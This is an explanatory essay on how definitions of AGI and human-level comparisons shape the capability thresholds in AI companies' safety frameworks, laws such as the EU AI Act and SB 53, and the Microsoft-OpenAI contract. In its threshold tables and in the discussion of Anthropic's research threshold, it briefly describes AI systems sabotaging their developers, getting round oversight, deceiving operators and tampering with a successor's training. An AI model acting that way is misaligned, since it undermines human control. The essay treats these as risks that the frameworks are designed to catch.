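# Human-Level Definitions of AI Generality and Their Effect on Safety Thresholds

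## What human-level AI, generality and capability thresholds mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with broad competence, unlike a program that only plays chess. Definitions of AGI conflict, but under most of them a system counts as general once it can do roughly what people can do. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks, which are policies that link a model's capabilities to the precautions the company must take. Many of the capability levels in these policies also refer to a human expert, novice or researcher. Whether comparing models with humans makes the policies better or worse at catching danger is an open question, and it is hard to answer partly because people use the main terms to mean different things.

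### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a specified level of capability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an "if-then commitment". In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, then the developer adds tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

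Developers usually work out the "if" by starting from the harm. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to a particular severe harm. In its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta starts with catastrophic outcomes, writes scenarios that could lead to them, and then identifies the key capabilities each scenario needs. The scenarios separate skilled attackers from unskilled ones, and states from everybody else. Those capabilities, at a stated level, become the threshold. Google DeepMind similarly looks for the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along a given path.

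The next step is an evaluation, which tests whether the model has the capability. It may consist of expert-written questions, a simulated attack, or a trial in which people attempt a task with and without the model. The trial measures uplift, which is how much more a person can accomplish with an AI system than without it. Developers also try to draw out everything the model can do, because a test that missed some of its abilities would make it look safer than it is.

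If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies the safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft. Others limit what users can obtain from the model once it is available. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight included conditions for halting development.

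Safety thresholds are meant to prevent harm, but they are written in terms of capability, mainly because developers can test capability. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body, treats capability thresholds as easier to measure than thresholds stated as levels of risk, and as a better proxy for risk than training compute. The Forum's general brief, *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), still describes capabilities as an indirect proxy for risk. A threat model can omit a path to harm, a capability description can specify more or less than the path requires, and a test can measure something other than the capability described. Any of the three can include a comparison with humans.

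### Four definitions of AGI

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), which argued that a military confrontation between rough equals would become unstable if machines fully automated their arms production. Gubrud used the term for the software that could do this. Such systems would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's criterion was whether they could replace human minds in these operations, so they did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Oddly, given how the term was later used, the same paper predicts that AI will take "varied and unexpected forms, bypassing human equivalence".

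OpenAI's 2018 charter compares AI with humans on economic rather than military tasks. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than humans at most economically valuable work.

Later definitions tried to make AGI measurable. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, separates generality from performance. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, and performance is how high that standard is, measured in human percentiles. The performance levels run from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled person) through "Competent", "Expert" and "Virtuoso" to "Superhuman". A system must reach a level on most tasks to be rated at that level, and may perform better on some of them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks,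 Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a single reference person. It defines AGI as matching or exceeding "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and turns that standard into a score across ten abilities.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gubrud, 1997 | The human brain, for complexity and speed; otherwise whoever would have run the operation | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations |
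| OpenAI, charter of 2018 | "Humans", with no further detail | Most economically valuable work |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | Unskilled people at the lowest AI level; then the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of adults who have the skill; then all humans | Most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills; no fixed list |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 | A well-educated adult, meaning one proficient in every area tested | Ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence |

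Definitions of AGI differ more than they seem to. Morris and colleagues placed several of them on their own scale. They put the view that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI at the "Emerging" level, the common idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do at "Competent", and OpenAI's definition at "Virtuoso", the 99th percentile. Two people can therefore agree about everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Something like this happened in September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*), while Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that by some older definitions AGI had arrived years before.

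*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It checks the claim against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on human ability tests, or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, did not, and the economic ones were inconclusive without data on jobs. The author did all the scoring alone, so the exact results deserve some caution. Still, the paper seems right that "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions.

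Some definitions of AGI don't mention people. METR's short overview, *AGI*, lists one that sets the threshold at $100 billion in profits and another that sets it at 10% growth in world output. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the profit test because the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

### What "human-level" leaves open

"Human-level" means equal to some human reference group on some set of tasks, and it means little until both are specified. The choice of group alone can change the result. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against that of people who are fluent and literate in English. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later Google DeepMind paper, proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A system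 that does organic chemistry about as well as a weak chemistry graduate would beat nearly everyone in that sample, most of whom have forgotten whatever chemistry they learned, but would fall below the median of adults trained in organic chemistry. Either result could appear in a headline as the system's "human percentile".

The choice of tasks matters as much, but the definitions are vaguer about it. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks a general system must master, or what share of them. They expect the share to be "very high" but below 100%, since individual people count as generally intelligent despite being bad at many things.

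Generality is also separate from level of ability. Musser contrasts the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, with the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. The idea of broad competence doesn't specify a human level, and Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who brought the term AGI into use, told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point".

### Three roles for the human reference

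A definition or threshold is anthropocentric if it takes humans as the reference, but there are three different things the reference may be doing.

A definition of human-level AI may determine which abilities count. Burnell and colleagues list ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. They hypothesise that a system with a serious weakness in any of these will fail at some real tasks that most people can do. The tasks in OpenAI's charter are those with economic value. In both cases, an ability outside the selection doesn't affect whether a system qualifies, however impressive or dangerous that ability is.

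A definition may use human performance as its scale. A percentile shows how a system ranks among people, not how much it can do. It also can't show further improvement once a system outperforms everyone. Morris and colleagues rate AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, as "outperforms 100% of humans", and a successor with a tenth of the errors would get the same rating. An absolute scale, such as the number of successful computer break-ins a model achieves in a week, would distinguish between systems that both outperform every human.

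A definition of human-level AI may also borrow its tests from human psychology. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people and give them to AI systems. Morris and colleagues are warier of this, because a test that works on people may not measure the same thing in a computer.

A definition or threshold need not use all three roles. Hendrycks and colleagues use all of them. Burnell and colleagues let humans select the tasks and set the scale, but want new, unpublished tests. People would take these tests under the same conditions as the AI systems to provide a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a chosen group on the same test. A threshold such as "breaks into a well-defended network without help" uses none of the roles, even though people built the network. An objection to anthropocentric thresholds therefore has to specify which role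 it targets. For instance, evidence that human intelligence tests mislead when given to machines is not an argument against a human scale.

### Late triggers, early triggers and blind spots

If a threshold fails to track danger, it can do so in three ways. The examples here are invented.

A late trigger is a threshold that a model has not yet met even though it already has the dangerous capability. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its model can do the whole job of a professional security tester. The model can already break into hospital networks on its own, but it doesn't meet the threshold because it writes muddled reports for clients and loses track of long projects.

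An early trigger is a threshold that appears met even though the real-world danger has not risen to match. Another company ties its safeguards to a written chemistry exam, and its new model outscores 90% of chemists with doctorates. But the obstacles to making a chemical weapon are getting and handling the materials, and people who use the model get no further than people who don't. The company then turns away legitimate chemists and has its safety staff work on the wrong problem, and these harms are easier to overlook.

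A blind spot is a risk-relevant capability that a threshold cannot detect because humans have no counterpart to it. Suppose a third company checks its models against a catalogue of human job skills, and its system can run as fifty thousand copies that each gain whatever any other copy learns within a second. No occupation involves that, so the catalogue omits it and evaluators don't test for it. A model that keeps improving will eventually set off a late trigger, but a blind spot remains however capable the system becomes.

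The late and early cases both depend on an uneven profile, often called "jagged", in which a system is strong at some abilities and weak at others. Suppose a definition of generality lists 100 tasks and requires human-median performance on 90 of them, while a particular attack requires only six. A system that has mastered 60 tasks, including those six, is dangerous but not yet general. A system that passes 95 tasks but fails one of the six is general but not dangerous for this attack. Abilities need not rise together. If they did, a system would meet both conditions at about the same time, and the wording of the definition would hardly matter. Morris and colleagues themselves warn that a system may be dangerous if it acquires strong chemical engineering skills before strong ethical reasoning.

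Blind spots arise when humans select the tasks as well as providing the scale, because nobody then includes skills that no human has. A human scale can still cover such skills, since Morris and colleagues count them, communicating with animals for example, as superhuman by definition.

### When a human yardstick might be the right one

There are reasons to doubt that human-level definitions of AGI are a good basis for safety thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by a human standard, but they list separately an AI that can engineer and produce a pandemic pathogen and an AI that can run cyber campaigns against critical infrastructure. They note that some strategically relevant types of AI can arrive before or after AGI. METR likewise holds that the severe risks it associates with AGI could emerge, to a lesser degree, from earlier systems. Burnell and colleagues expect to find cognitive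 processes in AI systems that humans lack. None of this shows that any actual threshold is badly placed, since a threshold need not mention AGI or general human ability.

On the other hand, the risk of severe harm depends partly on what people can do. Much of the present protection against biological attack rests on how few people have the skill to mount one, so the point at which a machine can supply the missing skill depends on people as much as on machines. The question in the Frontier Model Forum's biosafety brief, which would be hard to pose without reference to people, is whether a model significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

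Dropping the human comparison can also make thresholds worse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises the many frameworks that compare new models with existing AI systems. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, each can pass while the total rise in danger goes unchallenged. A human or non-AI baseline does not drift this way. The paper also complains that company thresholds often don't make clear whether the imagined attacker is a novice or an expert, so a vague human reference doesn't help much either.

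Morris and colleagues also suggest that the kind of risk changes as systems reach higher levels. In their view, risk below "Expert" comes mostly from people misusing or mishandling the system, while many of the most extreme concerns, such as a system that deceives its operators, are most likely to emerge at "Virtuoso" and above. If that is roughly correct, general human-level measures help indicate how dangerous a system is. But they present this as a first sketch, and add that the interface, the task and the user also greatly affect risk.

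It therefore matters a good deal which human quantity a threshold uses. The number of people who could carry out a given attack unaided belongs in any threat model for that attack, but the relevance of the median adult's score on a memory test is much less clear.

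## Where generality and human comparison enter frameworks, laws and contracts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish capability thresholds detailed enough to compare clause by clause in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI's is the oldest and may soon be replaced. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the rewrite in August, but OpenAI was still applying its existing thresholds in September.

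None of the seventeen thresholds in the three texts mentions AGI. The term appears at the start of OpenAI's framework, in a sentence about the company's mission.

### The seventeen thresholds

The companies' thresholds fall into four kinds. An assistance threshold describes a person or group the model helps. A replacement threshold describes a person or team whose work the model could take over. An outcome threshold describes a result the model achieves without people doing the work, and a rate threshold describes how fast AI itself is improving. The companies don't use these labels, and four of their thresholds combine two kinds.

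| Company | Threshold, in brief | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons: significantly helps people with a basic technical background to make and deploy them | Assistance |
| Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons: lets a well-funded team do without the world-leading specialist it would otherwise have to recruit | Assistance and replacement |
| Anthropic | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: has enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge that sabotage leading to catastrophe is plausible | Outcome |
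| Anthropic | Automated research: could replace the company's whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Replacement or rate |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, High: gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Assistance |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical, Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without human intervention | Assistance or outcome |
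| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets | Outcome |
| OpenAI | Cybersecurity, Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or plans and carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Outcome |
| OpenAI | Self-improvement, High: is worth as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | Assistance |
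| OpenAI | Self-improvement, Critical: is a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Replacement or rate |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, critical level: helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assistance |
| Google | The same domain, tracked level: helps the same actors enough to create a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Assistance |
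| Google | Cyber: helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Assistance |
| Google | Harmful manipulation: systematically and substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes contexts | Outcome |
| Google | Stealth and situational awareness: could get round basic oversight, so that Google cannot rule out its undermining human control | Outcome |
| Google | Research acceleration: has sped up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | Rate |
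| Google | Research automation: can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Replacement |

A few of these placements are arguable. Google's manipulation threshold counts as an outcome because the model does the persuading, but the result is a change in people. OpenAI's lower self-improvement threshold describes help given to researchers, but it uses a human engineer as the unit of measurement.

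Eleven of the seventeen thresholds refer to human help or human labour in at least one branch. In most of the assistance thresholds, the person is a possible attacker whose lack of skill currently protects others, and the model isn't measured against anyone. Only five thresholds measure the model against workers: the weapons specialist, Anthropic's research staff, the mid-career engineer, the research scientist whom OpenAI's system must surpass, and the Google team. Four of those five concern AI research, so any problems with using humans as the yardstick would mainly affect the AI research thresholds.

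None of the seventeen thresholds now mentions a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running on its own, which has no close human counterpart. Anthropic and OpenAI both used to track this ability. Anthropic changed it from a threshold to a checkpoint in 2024 because it had decided that the early levels of the ability did not call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved it to its "Research Categories", which have no thresholds, because it considered the threat model immature. OpenAI also gives a capability a threshold only if it can build tests that closely track the harm. So the lack of a human counterpart was not the reason for either company's change.

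### What evidence would show that each kind had been met

An uplift trial is the natural evidence for an assistance threshold. Its comparison needs a fixed baseline, because a novice with last year's chatbot is already better equipped than a novice was in 2020. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021, Google imagines a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for novel weapons, imagines one with only the best AI models of 2023. A baseline fixed in the past gets harder to reproduce every year, because volunteers keep what they have learned from chatbots even when experimenters take the chatbots away. Anthropic conceded in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) that its comparison with 2023 was hard to make in practice.

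None of the three companies gives a number for how much help is too much. Suppose that 1 in 100 novices completes some dangerous procedure without the model and 4 in 100 complete it with the model. The success rate has quadrupled, but 96% still fail. Whether that is "meaningful" or "significant" help depends on facts outside the trial. Google's wording helps identify those facts because it refers to added expected harm. If N people try in a year, the model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, and a success causes harm H, then the added expected harm per year is N × (p₁ − p₀) × H. The three extra percentage points add 0.6 successful attacks a year if there are twenty attempts a year, but only 0.003 if there is one attempt per decade. A trial can estimate the two probabilities, but N and H have to come from people who study attackers and weapons, and N may rise if would-be attackers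 hear that the model works.

Showing that a model can replace researchers is harder, because their job includes a lot that no test covers. A company could settle the question by taking the researchers off the work and seeing whether it continued, but no company will do that just to check a threshold. The realistic evidence is indirect, such as how much work the model finishes without correction, what staff report, and how the model performs on research tasks. Google allows itself to use information about its own progress here, reasoning that no outside group is likely to try harder at AI research than it does.

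The wording of the replacement thresholds also leaves room for dispute. Anthropic requires the model to do the work for no more than about five times the cost of the staff, and Google requires the costs to be roughly comparable. OpenAI sets no cost limit, so a superhuman research scientist would appear to qualify however expensive it was to run. Google's phrase "any team of researchers" could mean at least one team or every team, and AI might reach those two levels years apart.

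An outcome threshold is the easiest kind to confirm. If a model breaks into enough well-defended systems by itself, it has the capability, and evaluators don't need to compare it with a human. Failure proves much less, since the evaluators may not have brought out the model's full ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold. It explained that Astra, given suitable tools and access, could discover new weaknesses in a large number of well-defended systems and work out attacks on them without human direction. Evaluators must still interpret words such as "many" and "hardened", which describe the targets rather than human performance.

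The thresholds for sabotage and stealth take less evidence to cross than this, at least as written. Anthropic's applies once sabotage is plausible, and Google's applies once the company can't rule out a loss of human control. Anthropic's also depends on how the system is used. The same model could cross it at a company that lets AI run its training pipeline but not at one that uses AI only to draft emails.

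Thresholds based on the rate of AI progress need a measure of progress, a normal rate for comparison, and a reason to think that AI caused the change. AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the annual growth factor. In Anthropic's example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined growth is 9-fold, and double the normal rate would be 81-fold. OpenAI's threshold requires a generation of improvement, such as the step from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. In Anthropic's terms, five times the normal rate would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold growth in a year. This conversion is rough because OpenAI counts model generations rather than inputs, but OpenAI's rate threshold is clearly much more demanding than Anthropic's.

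Attributing faster progress to AI is also difficult, because a company may have hired more people or bought more chips. Anthropic excludes acceleration from those sources. A change in the rate of progress also takes time to detect. OpenAI calls its rate test a "lagging indicator" and pairs it with a leading indicator, the superhuman scientist. Google's acceleration threshold applies only when a model "has been used" to speed up progress, whereas Anthropic can act on an expected rate. Whether either approach gives enough warning depends on how abruptly automated research accelerates.

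### How Anthropic's research threshold moved

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from May 2025, had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of "an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It would cross the upper one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate AI development, which Anthropic defined as achieving in one year what would take two at the average rate of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year by multiplying yearly growth in computing power (4.2-fold), gains from better algorithms (2.8-fold) and gains from improvements made after training (3-fold). Two years of progress in one would therefore be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold.

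The lower threshold required security good enough to stop thieves who don't work for a state, and a written argument that Anthropic had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The upper threshold required security against theft by states. As a simpler preliminary check, Anthropic would treat a model as below both thresholds if it couldn't yet perform a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours.

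Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that a model was below a threshold, or else act as though the model had crossed it. By early 2026 it could barely show this for AI R&D-4, the threshold based on an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it announced on its policy updates page that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross AI R&D-4, but added that ruling the threshold out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

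The entry-level researcher does not appear in version 3.4. Anthropic now considers the research threshold met if its models could substitute for its "entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at up to five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons plausibly related to automated research. The doubling is now measured against the rate the company would expect or the best sustained rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI, whichever is faster.

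Anthropic has clarified the doubling test twice. In version 3.0, the test could mean either that AI capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were getting twice as much done. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the faster improvement in capabilities. The difference is large, because doubling the work put into research need not double the resulting progress. In July, it addressed a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools made up the whole difference. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, but Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the old trend might simply continue. It wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement", and admits that this has been hard to put into practice.

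The better explanation for the change is that AI R&D-4 was a loose proxy for the main danger behind it, which the notes to version 2.2 describe as an AI system carrying out sabotage inside the company. The threshold was based on the ability to do a junior researcher's whole job, but a system could be poor at much of that job and still be able to tamper with the training of its successor. Version 3.4 has a separate sabotage threshold that requires only a "moderate capacity" for autonomous operation and subterfuge, so for this risk Anthropic replaced a comparison with human work with a description of the harm. The history can also be read as a company moving a bar just as its models were about to clear it. The timing fits that reading, and the burden has changed too, since the threshold that replaced AI R&D-4 applies when Anthropic determines that a model has met it, not when Anthropic fails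 to show otherwise.

A wide gap remains between that threshold and the replacement of an entire research staff. Anthropic suggests that it may be sensible to add research thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter safeguards. Crossing the upper threshold makes a model "highly capable" in the policy's terms, which can oblige the company to commission an outside review of its risk report. Anthropic has also promised that if it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

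### Generality as a condition of legal coverage

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. But a law has to specify which models it covers before it can require anything of their developers, and generality matters a great deal at that step.

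The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets two levels of duties for providers of "general-purpose AI models", which must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. All providers of these models have basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation. Heavier duties, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents, apply to models with systemic risk. These are mainly models with "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

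Neither stage compares a model with people. The first depends on how many kinds of task the model can do, without requiring a human level of performance, and the second compares it with the most advanced models, which keep improving. A model that could help a terrorist in 2025 could help one just as much in 2028, when it might be far behind the most advanced models. The fixed threshold of 10²⁵ calculations partly offsets this, since a model doesn't fall below it with age.

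California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers "frontier models", defined as foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A foundation model must be trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The law's most demanding duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

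Human comparisons do appear elsewhere in SB 53, in its definition of catastrophic risk. Under that definition, a model could contribute to a catastrophe by giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The second comparison seems fairly harmless, since it uses existing crimes to describe a model's conduct and doesn't set a level of skill.

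Google's framework has also adopted the legal vocabulary. Its glossary defines the frontier models the framework covers as models that "display significant generality", perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. The framework's thresholds make sense without reference to generality, but a highly specialised Google model could in principle match a threshold's description and still fall outside that definition.

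Lawmakers had reasons for choosing generality. Thousands of developers train specialised models to read X-rays or forecast electricity demand, and making them all assess catastrophic risk would be wasteful. A general model reaches many more users, and its developer is less able to foresee how they will use it. Whether generality is also a good sign of danger is a separate question, best tested with a specialised model that has an obvious connection to danger.

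### Evo 2 as a test case

Evo 2 is a biological model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, released with several partners in 2025. It learned from DNA roughly as a chatbot learns from text, by predicting the next letter. It has 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. It can estimate whether a mutation is harmful and write new stretches of genome, but it can't hold a conversation.

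Evo 2 is clearly relevant to biological risk. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for safety reasons. Later in 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used the Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and sixteen of the designs worked in the laboratory. The result shows that a model can be very narrow by ordinary standards and still do something in biology that no person could do unaided. It doesn't show that Evo 2 is dangerous, because the designed viruses can't infect people and designing a genome is far from being able to make and spread a pathogen.

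It is unclear whether Evo 2 counts as a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. An explanatory passage in the Act suggests treating a model as significantly general if it has at least a billion parameters and has learned from a large amount of data without human labelling. Evo 2 easily meets that description. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use a different rule of thumb: more than 10²³ training calculations and the ability to produce language, or images or video from text. Evo 2 meets the first condition but not the second. Neither rule is conclusive, so the classification depends on whether many different tasks within genetics count as a wide range of tasks. They probably don't, since the guidelines treat models for chess or weather as too narrow. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research.

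Training takes about six calculations per parameter per letter of data, so Evo 2 needed about 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²), or 2.2 × 10²⁴ calculations. This is less than a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about one forty-fifth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

Evo 2 is therefore exempt in California whether or not it counts as general. Generality could be decisive for a successor trained by a rich company with fifty times as much compute. Its training data would be broad in one sense, since they covered all of life, and it could adapt to many tasks in biology. But its output would still be DNA, so it would be hard to say that it was designed for generality of output. SB 53 would probably not cover the successor, purely because it was narrow, even if it were the world's most capable tool for designing pathogens.

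The company thresholds would handle a narrow biological model better. Such a model could meet the first branch of OpenAI's Critical biological threshold, which requires only that it enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. It might well not meet the High threshold, which concerns help to novices, because a novice would not know how to use it. This is a good argument for defining thresholds by whom a model helps and what it helps them do. But the frameworks bind only the companies that wrote them, and most institutes that build biological models have not written one.

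The gap may be smaller in practice, because many dangerous uses of a specialised model would also involve a general one, such as a chatbot that runs the DNA model, interprets its output and plans the laboratory work. The law covers the general model, and a developer who tests it with specialised tools attached would see what the combination can do. Google tries to include such tools in its evaluations, and OpenAI's threshold refers explicitly to a model connected to tools and equipment. None of these measures covers an expert who works with the DNA model directly.

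### The contract in which AGI was a trigger

The one important document that attached consequences to AGI itself was Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI, which covered money and intellectual property. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 and received rights to use its technology, but those rights excluded AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had attained AGI, which OpenAI's charter defined as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

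This let OpenAI end a partner's rights by using a definition that hardly anyone could apply with confidence. The companies evidently saw the problem. In December 2024, *The Information* reported that they had privately agreed on a test of $100 billion in profits, which a court or an accountant could at least apply.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms for their partnership. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's exclusive right to sell access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last until AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to models and products would run to 2032 whether or not AGI was verified,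 and would include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not give the panel a definition of AGI to apply.

Microsoft and OpenAI removed the AGI clause altogether in April 2026. The new terms also loosened their exclusive arrangement so that OpenAI could offer its models on other platforms, according to the Chinese business report *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). The sums involved help explain why neither company would want them to depend on a disputed term. Microsoft earned $24.1 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including its share of revenue.

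OpenAI welcomed the world to "the AGI era" with GPT-6 Astra that September, about five months after the clause was removed. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have triggered a review by the panel, with billions of dollars depending on the result. Without the clause, OpenAI could use the term in a product launch without triggering anything in the contract.

### The objection that frameworks already avoid AGI

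One can argue that definitions of AGI have very little to do with safety thresholds. The frameworks tie safeguards to particular dangerous capabilities, which companies derive from particular threat models. OpenAI, for example, applied its Critical safeguards to Astra because of what the model could do to computer systems, and it would have had to apply them even if everyone had agreed that Astra was nowhere near AGI. On this view, bad definitions mainly distort public debate. They may lead people to think that serious danger begins when AGI arrives, or to relax when a company announces AGI and nothing obvious happens right away.

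The objection is right about the word "AGI", since none of the seventeen current thresholds can be shown to fire at the wrong time because of a poor definition of AGI. It is weaker against human comparison in general. A system that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff would need to plan, write code, judge which ideas are promising, learn from failed experiments and explain itself to others. This is close to the charter's definition of AGI, with one company's research department in place of the economy. It raises the same difficulty with uneven profiles, since a system might transform AI research while remaining very bad at some part of the job. The laws also use generality to decide whether a developer has any duties at all.

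Companies also write new thresholds in the language of public debate. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive as adding that the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grew. If companies or governments adopted such limits, further development would depend on the general comparison with humans that the frameworks avoid.

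In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the proposal, Downes (2026) notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity as a standard for measuring such progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. The measure is precise, but because it needs no human baseline, it doesn't show how a model compares with people. Measuring people's perplexity wouldn't provide a useful limit either. When Shlegeris and colleagues tested this in 2022, people predicted text worse than even small language models of the time, so a limit set at the human level would have come into force before ChatGPT existed.

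Downes dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is harsh, given that OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each successive threshold, as safety frameworks ordinarily do. But someone would still have to specify which people to compare systems with, on which tasks, and how far above them is too far. The growth in human capabilities that Altman mentions makes this harder, because people who work with AI tools can do more each year, and a limit defined relative to them would rise along with the systems it was supposed to restrain.

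## How general human cognition is, and what lies outside it

People who define AGI as human-level AI usually assume that human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and neural network pioneer, thinks this is false. In December 2025 he said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that people's sense of their own generality is an illusion, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied publicly that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". If LeCun is right, a threshold based on human abilities might leave out most of what a machine could do, though it is harder to determine whether it would leave out anything dangerous.

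### The argument that humans are specialists

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), LeCun and three co-authors discuss two reasons for calling human intelligence general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, moving around and thinking abstractly. The other is that people can train for almost any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then use humans as the model of it.

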